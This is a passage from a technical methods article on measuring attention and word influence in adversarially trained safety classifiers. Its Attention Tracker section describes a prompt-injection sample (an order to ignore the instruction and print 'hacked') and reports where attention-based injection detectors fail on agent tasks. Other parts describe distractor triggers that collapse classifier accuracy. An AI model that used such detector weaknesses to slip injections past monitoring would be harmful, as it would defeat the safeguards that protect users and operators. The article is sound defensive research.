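Version A is what the popular account predicts. The weight on "hurt" doubles, the weight on the distractor falls, and attention becomes a little more concentrated. In version B, attention becomes far more concentrated, effectively covering 3.8 tokens instead of 5.8, and the distractor loses exactly as much weight as in version A. But the weight on "hurt" falls to a third of its original value. Anyone who measured only entropy and distractor mass would conclude that version B fits the popular account at least as well as version A.

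The divergence is also larger for version B because it measures how far attention moved, not where it went. Researchers can use it to find heads that changed a lot, then examine those heads with the other measures. Mass per token matters in the first column, where the distractor has more mass than the keyword (0.25 against 0.15) only because it is two words long.

### Attention sinks

The attention weights in a row must sum to 1, even when a head's output isn't useful for the text. In such cases, many heads place the weight on a token with little meaning, called an attention sink. In GPT-2 and similar models, the sink is usually the first token, as *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the sinks in BERT's deeper layers are the separator and classification tokens.

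Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT. Most were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, so equal attention would have given the separators 1/64 of the total. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received over half of the attention.

Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separators when its function doesn't apply to the current word. One head in layer 8, for example, links direct objects to their verbs, and for words that aren't nouns it mostly attends to the separator. They also found that, from layer 5 on, small changes in the attention weights on the separators would have very little effect on the model's loss. Another possible explanation is that the separators gather information about the whole passage, which other tokens then read from them. If so, the separators' own attention should spread over the passage, but more than 90% of it went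 to the separators themselves.

By this reading, the head in version B has become mostly inactive on this text. That could be a good response to an attack, but the head isn't attending more closely to harm. The change could also be unrelated to the attack, because ordinary fine-tuning shifts attention toward the separator too.

A sink can still carry information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), which studies image transformers, counts a head as having a sink if at least 90% of the positions put at least half of their attention on the same token. It then compares the length of that token's value vector with the average length for the other tokens. If the ratio is 0.2 or less, the sink adds almost nothing to the head's output, and if it is 0.5 or more, the sink sends content to the rest of the input. The same check would help with version B. A short value vector at the separator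 would mean the head is nearly off, while a long one would mean it passes on whatever information the separator has gathered in earlier layers, possibly including information from "hurt".

Sinks can also form on tokens other than the first. BERT's last layers put a lot of attention on periods and commas. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in larger language models, extra sinks appear in the middle layers, where the main one weakens, so excluding the first token isn't enough for a classifier built on such a model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* traces that model's sink to three components and notes that other models have sinks even though they lack one or another of these components. Researchers should therefore look for the sinks in each model they study, for example by listing the tokens that get a large weight across many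 unrelated texts.

The obvious remedy is to remove the special tokens and rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. In the example this leaves six words:

| Measure on the six words | Before | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword share | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Distractor share | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.67 | 1.42 | 1.79 |

Version B had the most concentrated attention in the full row, but it has the least once the special tokens are excluded. Its six words share the remaining weight equally, which gives the maximum entropy for six tokens. A report that adversarial training "sharpened" attention therefore means little unless we know whether the special tokens were included.

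Rescaling can mislead in the other direction. If a head puts 0.98 of its attention on the separator, 0.015 on "hurt" and 0.005 on everything else, its rescaled keyword share is 0.75, although it hardly attends to the keyword. It is best to report the attention on the sinks along with the rescaled numbers.

### Which rows and which heads

For a text of $n$ tokens, each head has $n$ rows of attention weights. The measures above use only the classification token's row, because the verdict comes from that token. They therefore miss indirect routes. For example, a head in layer 3 might copy information about "hurt" into the vector for "you", and a head in layer 10 might then copy it from "you" to the classification token. The classification token's row would show attention to "you" and none to "hurt".

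Averaging over all rows instead picks up the step from "hurt" to "you". But in a 100-token text, the classification token's row then makes up only 1% of the average, and many of the other rows may have no effect on the verdict. Muscato and colleagues tried both versions with hate-speech models they had trained to attend to the words annotators had marked. The average worked better on HateXplain and the classification token's row worked better on the Brazilian comments, so neither is a safe default.

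Clark and colleagues measured BERT before fine-tuning and found that the two choices gave similar entropies in most layers but not in the last one. There, the classification token's row had an entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to equal attention over about 49 tokens. Fine-tuning a classifier starts from this broad row, so its entropy can fall a lot in both arms.

For classifiers like Llama Guard 2, the last token's row takes the place of the classification token's. Averaging over rows is a worse idea in these models, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose every row of an eight-token text spreads its attention equally over the tokens it can reach. The first token then gets an average of

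$$\frac18\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac18\right) \approx 0.34,$$

while the last token gets $\frac18 \cdot \frac18 \approx 0.016$. The first token seems to be about 22 times as important, purely because of its position. An attack that adds words at the start of a text would look far more distracting than one that adds them at the end.

Using a single row could also save memory. Fast implementations of attention don't return the weights, so researchers have to switch to a slower one that stores a full $n \times n$ table for every head. In one recent test of a prompt-injection detector, the switch raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens.

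Researchers also have to decide whether to average attention over heads. Averaging within each layer, as Gao and colleagues did, gives one curve but hides heads that shift in opposite directions, so it is better to start with single heads and use the average as a summary.

Comparing single heads is straightforward if both arms come from the same checkpoint, because head 7 in layer 8 of one classifier then has a direct counterpart in the other. Matching heads by position doesn't work for models that were pretrained separately. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous token in the Pythia family of language models. These heads consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the network varied considerably from seed to seed. Researchers who compare such models have to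 match heads by what the heads attend to, as Bali and colleagues did.

### Length, seeds and 144 tests

Longer texts have higher entropy and lower keyword mass even if the head works the same way. The maximum entropy is 2.08 nats for 8 tokens and 4.85 for 128. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers can divide entropy by $\ln n$ and keyword mass by $|K|/n$, the share keywords would get if every token received equal attention. In the example, "hurt" starts with 1.2 times its equal share and ends with 2.4 times in version A and 0.4 times in version B.

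If both classifiers read the same texts, length affects them equally, so its effect mostly cancels out in a comparison between them. Many attacks add words, though, so the effect doesn't cancel out in a comparison between attention on original texts and attention on attacked ones. A useful comparison for an attacked text is the original with harmless text of the same length added in the same place.

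Text length also affects how noisy the measurements are. Bali and colleagues varied their prompts from 5 to 50 tokens and found that models trained with different seeds matched each other much less closely on longer prompts. Noise estimates from short test sentences will therefore be too low for the comments and documents a real filter processes.

For keyword mass, the simplest way to handle this noise is to subtract the control classifier's value from the adversarial classifier's within each seed, then check whether the difference has the same sign across seeds. If adversarial training has no systematic effect, the differences should average about zero. Divergence needs a different baseline because it can't be negative, and two classifiers that differ only in the order of their training texts will have a divergence above zero in nearly every head. Researchers can measure this baseline by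 training a second control classifier from the same checkpoint with a different order of texts and calculating its divergence from the first. If the two controls differ by 0.03 in some head, a divergence of 0.03 between the adversarial classifier and a control in that head is not evidence of an effect.

Testing all 144 of BERT's heads at the usual 5% level produces about seven false positives when nothing has changed. Testing the 1,024 heads of Llama Guard 2 produces about 51. The strictest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so a BERT head needs a p-value below $0.05/144 \approx 0.00035$. This is hard to reach with few seeds. If a test uses only the direction of each difference, the smallest possible p-value with ten seeds is $2/2^{10} \approx 0.002$, and it takes 13 seeds to get below the Bonferroni limit.

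A milder option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. Muscato and colleagues use this kind of correction for their own comparisons. In its standard form, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{144}\cdot 0.05,$$

and accept the first $k$ heads. With ten seeds and the same simple test, at least six heads would have to move the same way in every seed before any of them passed.

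A permutation test needs fewer seeds. Researchers swap the labels "adversarial" and "control" in a random selection of seeds, recompute all 144 average shifts, and record the largest. They repeat this many times and accept only heads whose real shift is larger than 95% of these maxima. A head can pass with six seeds, because there are 64 ways to swap the labels and the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. The test also takes into account that heads often change together.

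In all of these tests, the number of observations is the number of seeds. With 5,000 texts and one pair of classifiers, almost every head will show a "significant" difference, but this only means that these two classifiers differ. Another training run might well reverse the direction of the difference.

Following only the heads with the highest keyword mass before training is also risky. Some of them scored high partly by chance, so their scores will tend to fall, and this may be mistaken for an effect of adversarial training. The same fall should appear in the control arm. Choosing the heads on one set of texts and seeds and testing them on another avoids the problem.

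### Attention Tracker and its re-tests

The most carefully tested use of attention mass in AI safety is a detector for prompt injections. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, measure attention to a trusted instruction instead of keywords. Suppose an application tells a language model to analyze the attitude of a sentence, and the sentence turns out to be an order to ignore the instruction and print "hacked". Just before the model answers, Attention Tracker takes the last token's row in head $h$ of layer $l$ and adds up the weights $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ on the tokens of the instruction $I$:

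$$\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(I) = \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i^{l,h}.$$

In some heads this sum drops sharply when the input contains an injection. To find them, Hung and colleagues used 30 random sentences and the same 30 sentences with a crude attack at the end. They kept a head if

$$(\mu_N - k\sigma_N) - (\mu_A + k\sigma_A) > 0,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's score on normal ($N$) and attacked ($A$) inputs, and $k$ is 4. For example, a head that averages 0.60 on normal inputs and 0.20 on attacked ones, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04, has a gap of 0.40. It needs more than $4 \times 0.07 = 0.28$, so it passes. The average score of the chosen heads is the focus score, and an input with a focus score below a threshold counts as an attack.

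The choice of attention heads made a large difference to detection. Hung and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so guessing would score 0.5. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on a public set of short injections from the company deepset, averaging over all heads scored 0.821, using the best 0.3% (about three heads) scored 0.986, and a stricter choice that left about one head scored 0.869. A study that averages over all heads could therefore miss a strong effect in a few of them.

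Hung and colleagues also reported that the same heads stood out on three datasets and that input length hardly mattered. If so, users could choose the heads once, on artificial sentences, and apply them anywhere. Two papers from October 2026 tested this.

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) used the same five language models and added three datasets closer to the work of AI agents. LLMail-Inject contains attacks on an email assistant. InjecAgent hides attacks in the output of software tools. AgentDojo puts them in multi-step tasks, and the paper used those involving banking and the messaging service Slack. The table shows the average AUROC for choosing heads on artificial sentences, for choosing them on training examples from the same dataset, and for Kawasaki and Lee's own method, which learns a weight for every head from those examples.

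| Test data | Heads from artificial sentences | Heads from the same dataset | Learned weights from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The original result on short injections still held, but on AgentDojo the detector was barely better than guessing. AgentDojo inputs are much longer, and the focus scores of harmless and attacked inputs largely overlap. Choosing new attention heads solved the problem on InjecAgent but not on AgentDojo.

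Kawasaki and Lee examined the learned weights for one model, Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters. On AgentDojo, about 42% of the heads attended more to the trusted instruction during an attack, the opposite of the pattern Attention Tracker relies on. Its selection rule discards all such heads, while the learned weights can use them. The AgentDojo weights were also almost unrelated to those for the other datasets, with cosine similarities between 0.06 and 0.17, compared with 0.80 between two resamples of AgentDojo's own training data. The exact figures are uncertain because the AgentDojo test had only 51 examples and the direction was unstable for about a quarter of the heads. Still, a researcher who searches only for heads that move toward safety keywords would also miss those that move the other way, and would usually find some that fit even if just as many move away.

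Kawasaki and Lee also found that the published code differed from the paper. The code divides the attention on the instruction by the total attention on the instruction and the data, which excludes attention on sinks outside these two parts, much as in the rescaled table above. It also added an extra start token to the input of most of the models, which moved every later token by one position, so the code measured attention on slightly the wrong words. The results on short injections were still good after this was corrected. An off-by-one error could distort the results more in a study of keywords, where the set often contains a single token. Printing the tokens that the code selects is an easy way to catch the error.

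Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested the method on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They used the same kind of artificial sentences to choose new heads for each model, 19 for Qwen and 12 for Gemma. They separated attacks that the model obeyed from attacks that it didn't, and compared each group with the same 1,000 harmless inputs. The AUROC for attacks that worked was 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma, compared with 0.691 and 0.636 for attacks that failed.

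In these models, low attention to the instruction is a much better sign that the model is about to obey an injection than that an injection is present. Gupta and Tembey caution that the two groups may also differ in wording, length or type of attack. The result suggests reporting attention separately for attacks that fool a safety classifier and attacks that don't. Adversarial training reduces the number of successful attacks, and that alone could change the average attention on attacked texts.

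The re-tests mostly leave open whether the original thresholds still work. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks inputs, so it can stay high even if all the scores shift and the original threshold fails. Gupta and Tembey deliberately ignored the original thresholds. In Kawasaki and Lee's results on AgentDojo, however, the scores of harmless and attacked inputs overlap so much that no threshold can separate them.

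## Measuring how much a word influences the verdict

Attention mass, entropy and divergence can't show how much a word influences the verdict, because they don't account for the size of the value vectors or what the rest of the classifier does with a head's output.

### What a head passes on

After averaging the value vectors, a head multiplies the result by an output matrix. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, fold these steps into one. With $a_j$ again for the attention weight on token $j$, and $u_j$ for its value vector after multiplication by the output matrix, the head's output is

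$$o = \sum_j a_j u_j,$$

and the size of token $j$'s contribution is $a_j \lVert u_j \rVert$, its value-weighted attention. An invented example shows how this can reverse the picture:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of vector | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| keyword | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| distractor | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |

The distractor contributes twice as much as the keyword, even though the keyword gets three times as much attention. If adversarial training shortened the distractor's vector from 3 to 0.5, its contribution would fall to 0.05, but a plot of attention weights would look the same.

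In BERT before fine-tuning, Kobayashi and colleagues found that these lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, although in one head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Separators got high weights but contributed little because their vectors were short, which supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that heads attend to separators when they have nothing to add. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, while their attention weights were hardly related to frequency. BERT can evidently give a word less influence without giving it less attention. Conversely, *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) points out that a long value vector would let a model always take a word into account, whatever its attention weight. A toxicity classifier could treat slurs this way.

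Direction matters as well as length, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore multiply three factors:

$$c_j = a_j \cdot \frac{\lVert u_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert} \cdot \cos(o, u_j).$$

The cosine is 1 if the token's vector points the same way as the head's output and negative if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Within a head, the contribution weights sum to 1. Suppose that in the example above the keyword's and distractor's vectors are at right angles, and the remaining attention falls on a separator with a value vector of zero. The keyword's contribution weight is then 0.2 and the distractor's is 0.8.

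In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution weights for tokens after the first. Attention weights and directions together explained 83%. To test contribution weights, Cunningham and Muça Cirone zeroed the value vectors of the tokens that each measure ranked highest and recorded how much worse four language models became at predicting text. Contribution weights were best at finding the tokens that mattered, and attention weights were worst. All four models generate text, so the ranking could differ for BERT classifiers.

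Their results also complicate the test for inactive heads, which assumes that a sink with a short value vector has little effect. In Llama, the sink's value vector pointed slightly against the other tokens' vectors and cancelled many small contributions. Predictions got worse as the researchers shrank the sink's vector toward zero.

Even a contribution weight describes only what enters the token's vector at one point. In the example, the distractor supplies 80% of the head's output, but it has no effect on the verdict if later layers don't use its direction. Information also travels through other heads, the feed-forward networks and the connections that carry each vector past them. Reading attention as influence also relies on two assumptions that can fail in a trained classifier. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) identifies these as the assumptions that a position still represents its original word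 in deep layers and that attention weights trace the flow of meaningful content.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two premises on recurrent networks with a single attention layer. They argued that if attention explains a verdict, words with high attention weights should also rank high on other measures of importance, and moving the attention to different words should change the verdict.

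To test the first premise, they compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. They used Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. On short movie reviews, tau averaged about 0.35 for gradients and 0.30 for deletion, so the rankings agreed on roughly two thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, tau for gradients rose to about 0.6. Mixing words together before attention evidently weakens the link, and transformers mix words in every layer.

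To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace held the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights came close to its maximum of 0.69. In one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the alternative ones on "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 with both. Randomly shuffling the weights also often had little effect on the output.

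In one exception, shuffling a model's attention changed the output a lot when the model had detected diabetes in a hospital record. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words were strong evidence of the disease, so the verdict depended on attending to them. Explicit slurs might work similarly in a toxicity filter, but implied threats probably wouldn't.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first experiment convincing but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without asking whether any trained attention layer would produce them. An average movie review in the data has 179 tokens, so it isn't surprising that a search succeeds when it can adjust 179 weights and has only one output to preserve. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

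They then tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records. The model barely uses attention on the news articles, so changing it there proves little. They also trained eight models with different random seeds to see how much attention varies from the seed alone. It varied a lot for records without diabetes, which made the divergent weights from the search less impressive.

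Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole models to copy the original's outputs while moving their attention away from the original's. This was harder than adjusting each text separately, but it worked. On movie reviews, one such model's output differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, while its attention had a mean divergence of 0.405, with no loss in F1. They then gave fixed attention weights to a small network that processed each word in isolation. On movie reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a more divergent model. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered, even though the verdict didn't require them.

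Both sides agree that models can give nearly the same outputs with very different attention. This is the most important result for comparing two trained classifiers, because it means that a difference in attention between the adversarial and control arms doesn't show that they use words differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter's models diverged in attention because their training rewarded it, so the result shows that such divergence is possible, not that adversarial training usually causes it. Their use of seeds as a baseline applies directly here, but their numbers don't, because a single attention layer on a recurrent network is very different from BERT's 144 heads.

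Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) later found, in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, that how well attention weights explain an output depends on the type of attention. They measured how much information each vector entering the attention layer carried about the output. The weights matched this information best in recurrent networks with additive attention, an older type that scores words with a small neural network, and less well with dot-product attention, the type used in transformers. When weights were nearly equal, their order didn't match the order of the information, so small changes in a head's ranking of words mean little.

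Dangal and Shakya (2026) ran the most direct test on transformers in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, which raised average attention on those tokens by 16–24%. This had no effect on the predictions they tested in GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model did somewhat worse, though they ran only two seeds, and gains and losses in a fourth model roughly cancelled. Replacing the same kinds of words affected predictions in some models. The researchers concluded that such words matter through the information in their vectors, not the attention they receive. However, they had confirmed the increase in attention only over short distances, and the tests that showed no effect involved longer ones.

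### Deleting, replacing and inserting words

The simplest way to measure influence is to change a word and run the classifier again. It is best to measure the change in the logit,

$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of harm. Probabilities compress changes near 0 and 1. A drop of 1.65 in the logit takes a text from 0.99 to 0.95 but takes another from 0.60 to 0.22. For a classifier like Llama Guard 2, the equivalent is the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe" before the softmax.

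Write $x_{-j}$ for text $x$ without word $j$, $x_{j\to w}$ for the text with word $w$ in its place, and $x \oplus d$ for the text with $d$ inserted. The three basic measures are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{deletion:}\quad & s(x) - s(x_{-j})\\
\text{replacement:}\quad & s(x) - s(x_{j\to w})\\
\text{insertion:}\quad & s(x \oplus d) - s(x).
\end{aligned}$$

Deleting words one at a time can understate the influence of words that have the same effect. Suppose "You idiot, you moron" has a logit of 3.0. Deleting either insult lowers it to 2.8, but deleting both lowers it to −2.0. The single deletions suggest that neither word matters much, although together they account for a drop of 5.0. Researchers should therefore also delete all of a text's keywords at once. Replacement measures a word's influence only relative to its substitute, so the result for "idiot" depends on whether "fool" or "plumber"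 takes its place.

Insertion is the natural test for distractors, because an attacker can do it too. Define distractor influence over $N$ texts as the mean change in the logit,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s(x_i \oplus d_i) - s(x_i)\big],$$

and the flip rate as the share of those texts whose label changes. Harmful and harmless texts need separate averages, since an attacker wants to lower the first and a false alarm comes from raising the second. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel. If four texts change by −2.0, +1.5, −0.5 and +1.0, the mean is zero although the average size of the change is 1.25, so it helps to report both.

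The two classifiers may also have different logit scales. Suppose a distractor lowers the logit by 1.0 in the control, where harmful and harmless texts differ by 4 on average, and by 1.5 in the adversarially trained classifier, where they differ by 8. The raw change is larger after adversarial training, but it has fallen from 25% to 19% of the average difference. The flip rate is unaffected by the logit scale but depends on how close the texts were to the threshold, so neither the logit change nor the flip rate is enough alone.

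The measurement should also control for position. Dangal and Shakya found that inserting commas improved language models' predictions when the commas fell at likely clause boundaries, and that the improvement didn't come from simply adding more commas. But their control inserted random words at random positions, so it didn't separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. A distractor and its control word should go into the same positions, preferably several, because position strongly affected the attacks that Howe and colleagues tested.

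### Gradients and attention links

Gradients estimate the influence of every word at once. Let $e_j$ be the vector of word $j$ and $g_j$ the gradient of the logit with respect to it. Moving the vector to $e'$ changes the logit by approximately

$$g_j \cdot (e' - e_j).$$

Setting $e' = 0$ gives $g_j \cdot e_j$ as the estimated drop from removing the word. The length $\lVert g_j\rVert$ measures how much a small change in the worst direction would matter. Both are cheap but only reliable for small changes, and swapping one word for another is a large one. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline $b$, such as all zeros, to the real text:

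$$(e_j - b_j)\cdot\int_0^1 g_j\big(b+\alpha(e-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Added up over all words, these scores equal the difference between the logit of the text and that of the baseline.

Gradients are harder to interpret after adversarial training on word vectors, because this training directly favors small loss gradients, which limit how much an attack can raise the loss. A fall in every word's gradient may therefore only show that the training worked as designed. Each word's share of the total gradient is more informative. Kitada and Iyatomi reported that attention and gradients agree more closely after adversarial training, but for the same reason, this could come from a change in either the attention or the gradients.

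Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, apply integrated gradients to attention weights instead of words. They treat the output $F$ as a function of a layer's attention weights $A$, scale all of them up from zero, and add up the gradients along the way. For head $h$, with weights $A_h$, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha,$$

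where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. In practice they replace the integral with an average over 20 steps, which takes about a second for a 128-token text. Each entry scores one link, meaning one token's attention to another. A weight of 0.30 with an average gradient of 0.1 scores 0.03, while a weight of 0.10 with an average gradient of 2 scores 0.20. In their BERT example, links to the separator had large weights and small attributions. One weakness is that the scaled weights no longer sum to 1, so most of the steps describe a network in a state it never reaches in normal use.

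Hao and colleagues used the method to find distractors on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They computed attributions for 3,000 pairs, took the words joined by the strongest links, and inserted those words into other pairs at the same relative positions. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence cut accuracy from 82.87% to 0.80% on pairs where that sentence followed from the first. Two other distractors cut it to 1.83% and 2.99%.

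This is evidence that a BERT classifier can depend on words that seem irrelevant to the task. But an extra word can add a claim to the second sentence that the first one doesn't support, so some of the new verdicts may have been correct. That objection applies less to their movie-review test, where they excluded openly emotional words and the strongest trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 92.79% to 54.95%. Researchers could search for triggers the same way in the control arm of a safety classifier, then insert them into new texts and compare distractor influence in both arms.

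### Why repeated masking misleads

Many studies extend deletion by removing words one after another, starting with the most important, and scoring how quickly the output changes. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, show why such scores are unsafe for comparing classifiers. They ranked words with integrated gradients and replaced them in turn with the token for unknown words until the label changed. With $f(T_k)$ for the share of text $T_k$ they had to replace, the score over $K$ texts is

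$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(T_k).$$

A ten-token text that changes label after three replacements scores 0.7. One that never changes scores 0.

They compared a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier for toxic Wikipedia comments. The two were almost equally good, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7 out of 100, but BERT's fidelity was 30.4% and RoBERTa's was 11.8%. As words were removed, RoBERTa kept its label to the end on 86% of the comments and BERT on only 9%. About 91% of the comments in this dataset are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. BERT must have labelled most of the harmless comments toxic once enough words were gone, and this error gave it the higher fidelity score.

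Heavily masked texts look like nothing in the training data, so training doesn't prepare the classifier to score them sensibly. In one example, a sentiment classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99% probability of being positive. The probability fell to 72% after three replacements, then rose back to 95% when only "words" was left. Masking also resembles an attack that removes words, so a classifier that resists such attacks can get a lower score because of that resistance.

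Crothers and colleagues then trained 32 classifiers on adversarial examples, one for each combination of four attacks, four datasets and two models. This is how fidelity on ordinary texts changed for three of the datasets:

| Classifier | Before | After, range over four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, movie reviews | 49.1% | 45.4–49.9% |
| RoBERTa, movie reviews | 45.5% | 42.0–49.2% |
| BERT, Wikipedia comments | 30.4% | 41.2–64.3% |
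| RoBERTa, Wikipedia comments | 11.8% | 28.0–61.3% |
| BERT, Civil Comments | 10.3% | 32.1–80.5% |
| RoBERTa, Civil Comments | 5.0% | 60.3–86.9% |

On the fourth dataset, tweets about climate change, the scores hardly changed. On attacked texts, some scores rose and others fell. For RoBERTa on Civil Comments, another toxicity dataset, fidelity rose from 20.1% to 40.0% with one attack and fell from 20.5% to 1.0% with another. Crothers and colleagues concluded that adversarial training has no consistent effect on these scores.

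For toxicity classifiers on ordinary text, though, the score rose in all 16 cases. The classifiers may have learned to rely on a few harmful words. But when most comments are harmless, the score also rises if a classifier starts calling nearly empty texts toxic, and the published scores are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Even when the classifier handles masked text well, masking scores can also differ between models whose inputs are ranked equally accurately. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two linear models whose four inputs contribute (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) to the output. Removing inputs from the largest contribution to the smallest and averaging the total drop after each step gives 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Both rankings are perfect, and the second model scores higher only because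 it depends mainly on one input.

To fix this, they find the lowest and highest scores that any order of removal could give, and report where the actual score falls between them. They recommend this even for models that differ only in their random seed. The method requires a search for every text, which took about one minute for 100 tokens and ten minutes for 512 on a BERT model with a fast graphics processor. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses a correction that needs less computation and is based on a blank input, along with "soft" measures that weaken words instead of removing them. These corrections make scores easier to compare, but the altered texts are still unlike normal text.

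### Natural replacements and what they cost

A better way to compare two classifiers is to replace one word with another that still leaves an ordinary sentence. Replacing "imbeciles" with "experts" in the earlier insult should lower the logit, because the sentence is no longer insulting. Replacing "observations" with "remarks" should leave it almost unchanged. If the popular account of adversarial training is correct, the first effect stays large and the second shrinks. If both shrink by the same proportion, the classifier has become less sensitive to words in general.

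Most of the effort goes into checking by hand that each new sentence reads naturally and has the intended label. Replacing one keyword and one distractor in each of 500 texts, with three replacements per word, produces 3,000 sentences to check, or 9,000 judgments if three annotators check each one. A language model can suggest the replacements, but people still have to check them for reversed meanings.

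Using small samples to save money is risky. When Dangal and Shakya repeated their own replacement experiment with identical settings, the average effect varied by up to a factor of two, which they attributed to the choice of texts. Running both arms on the same sentences removes much of the sampling noise from their comparison. Dangal and Shakya had replaced words with a line break, which they later called a possible confound because line breaks carry information about structure.

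The replacements should also come from a different source than the training attack, since A2T already trains the classifier on many synonym swaps. The test doesn't work on texts without keywords, like the sexist joke about sandwiches. Annotators would have to rewrite the whole sentence, which would measure the influence of the whole joke rather than of any word in it.

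## Testing which heads the verdict depends on

Changing words in the input shows which words affect the verdict, but not which attention heads carry their influence. Identifying those heads requires researchers to intervene on them while the classifier runs. They can use head ablation, which removes a head's output, or attention replacement, which keeps the head active but changes its attention weights. Ablation is simpler, but it removes the head's value vectors along with its attention weights, so it can show that a head matters without showing that its attention pattern does.

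### Head ablation, step by step

To compare an adversarially trained classifier with its control, researchers can proceed as follows:

1. Pick equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts that both classifiers label correctly.
2. Attack these texts twice, once against each classifier, and keep both sets of attacked texts.
3. Run all the texts through both classifiers and record the logit of the correct label, $z$. This is the earlier logit $s$ for a harmful text and $-s$ for a harmless one.
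4. Switch off one head, run the texts again, and record how far $z$ drops. Repeat this for every head.
5. Average the drops separately for harmful and harmless texts.
6. Choose the interesting heads on half of the texts and measure their effects again on the other half.

The second step needs two sets of attacks, one against each classifier, because an attack often fools only the model it targets. In *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, Lujia Shen and colleagues tested attacked texts on a second classifier trained on the same data, and only 26–58% of them fooled it. If researchers attack only the control, the other classifier will look more robust than it is.

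A positive drop means the head supports the correct verdict, and a negative one means it works against it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends logit differences partly because they reveal components with negative effects. These invented drops show three ways a head could change:

| Head | Control, clean text | Control, attacked text | Adversarially trained, clean text | Adversarially trained, attacked text |
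|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

After adversarial training, attacks no longer make head A push the classifier away from the correct verdict. The classifier has mostly stopped using head B and has started using head C. If every head's drop is the same in both classifiers, the gain in robustness probably doesn't come from these heads. These results don't show which tokens a head attends to, so researchers still need to measure its keyword mass.

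### What to put in the head's place

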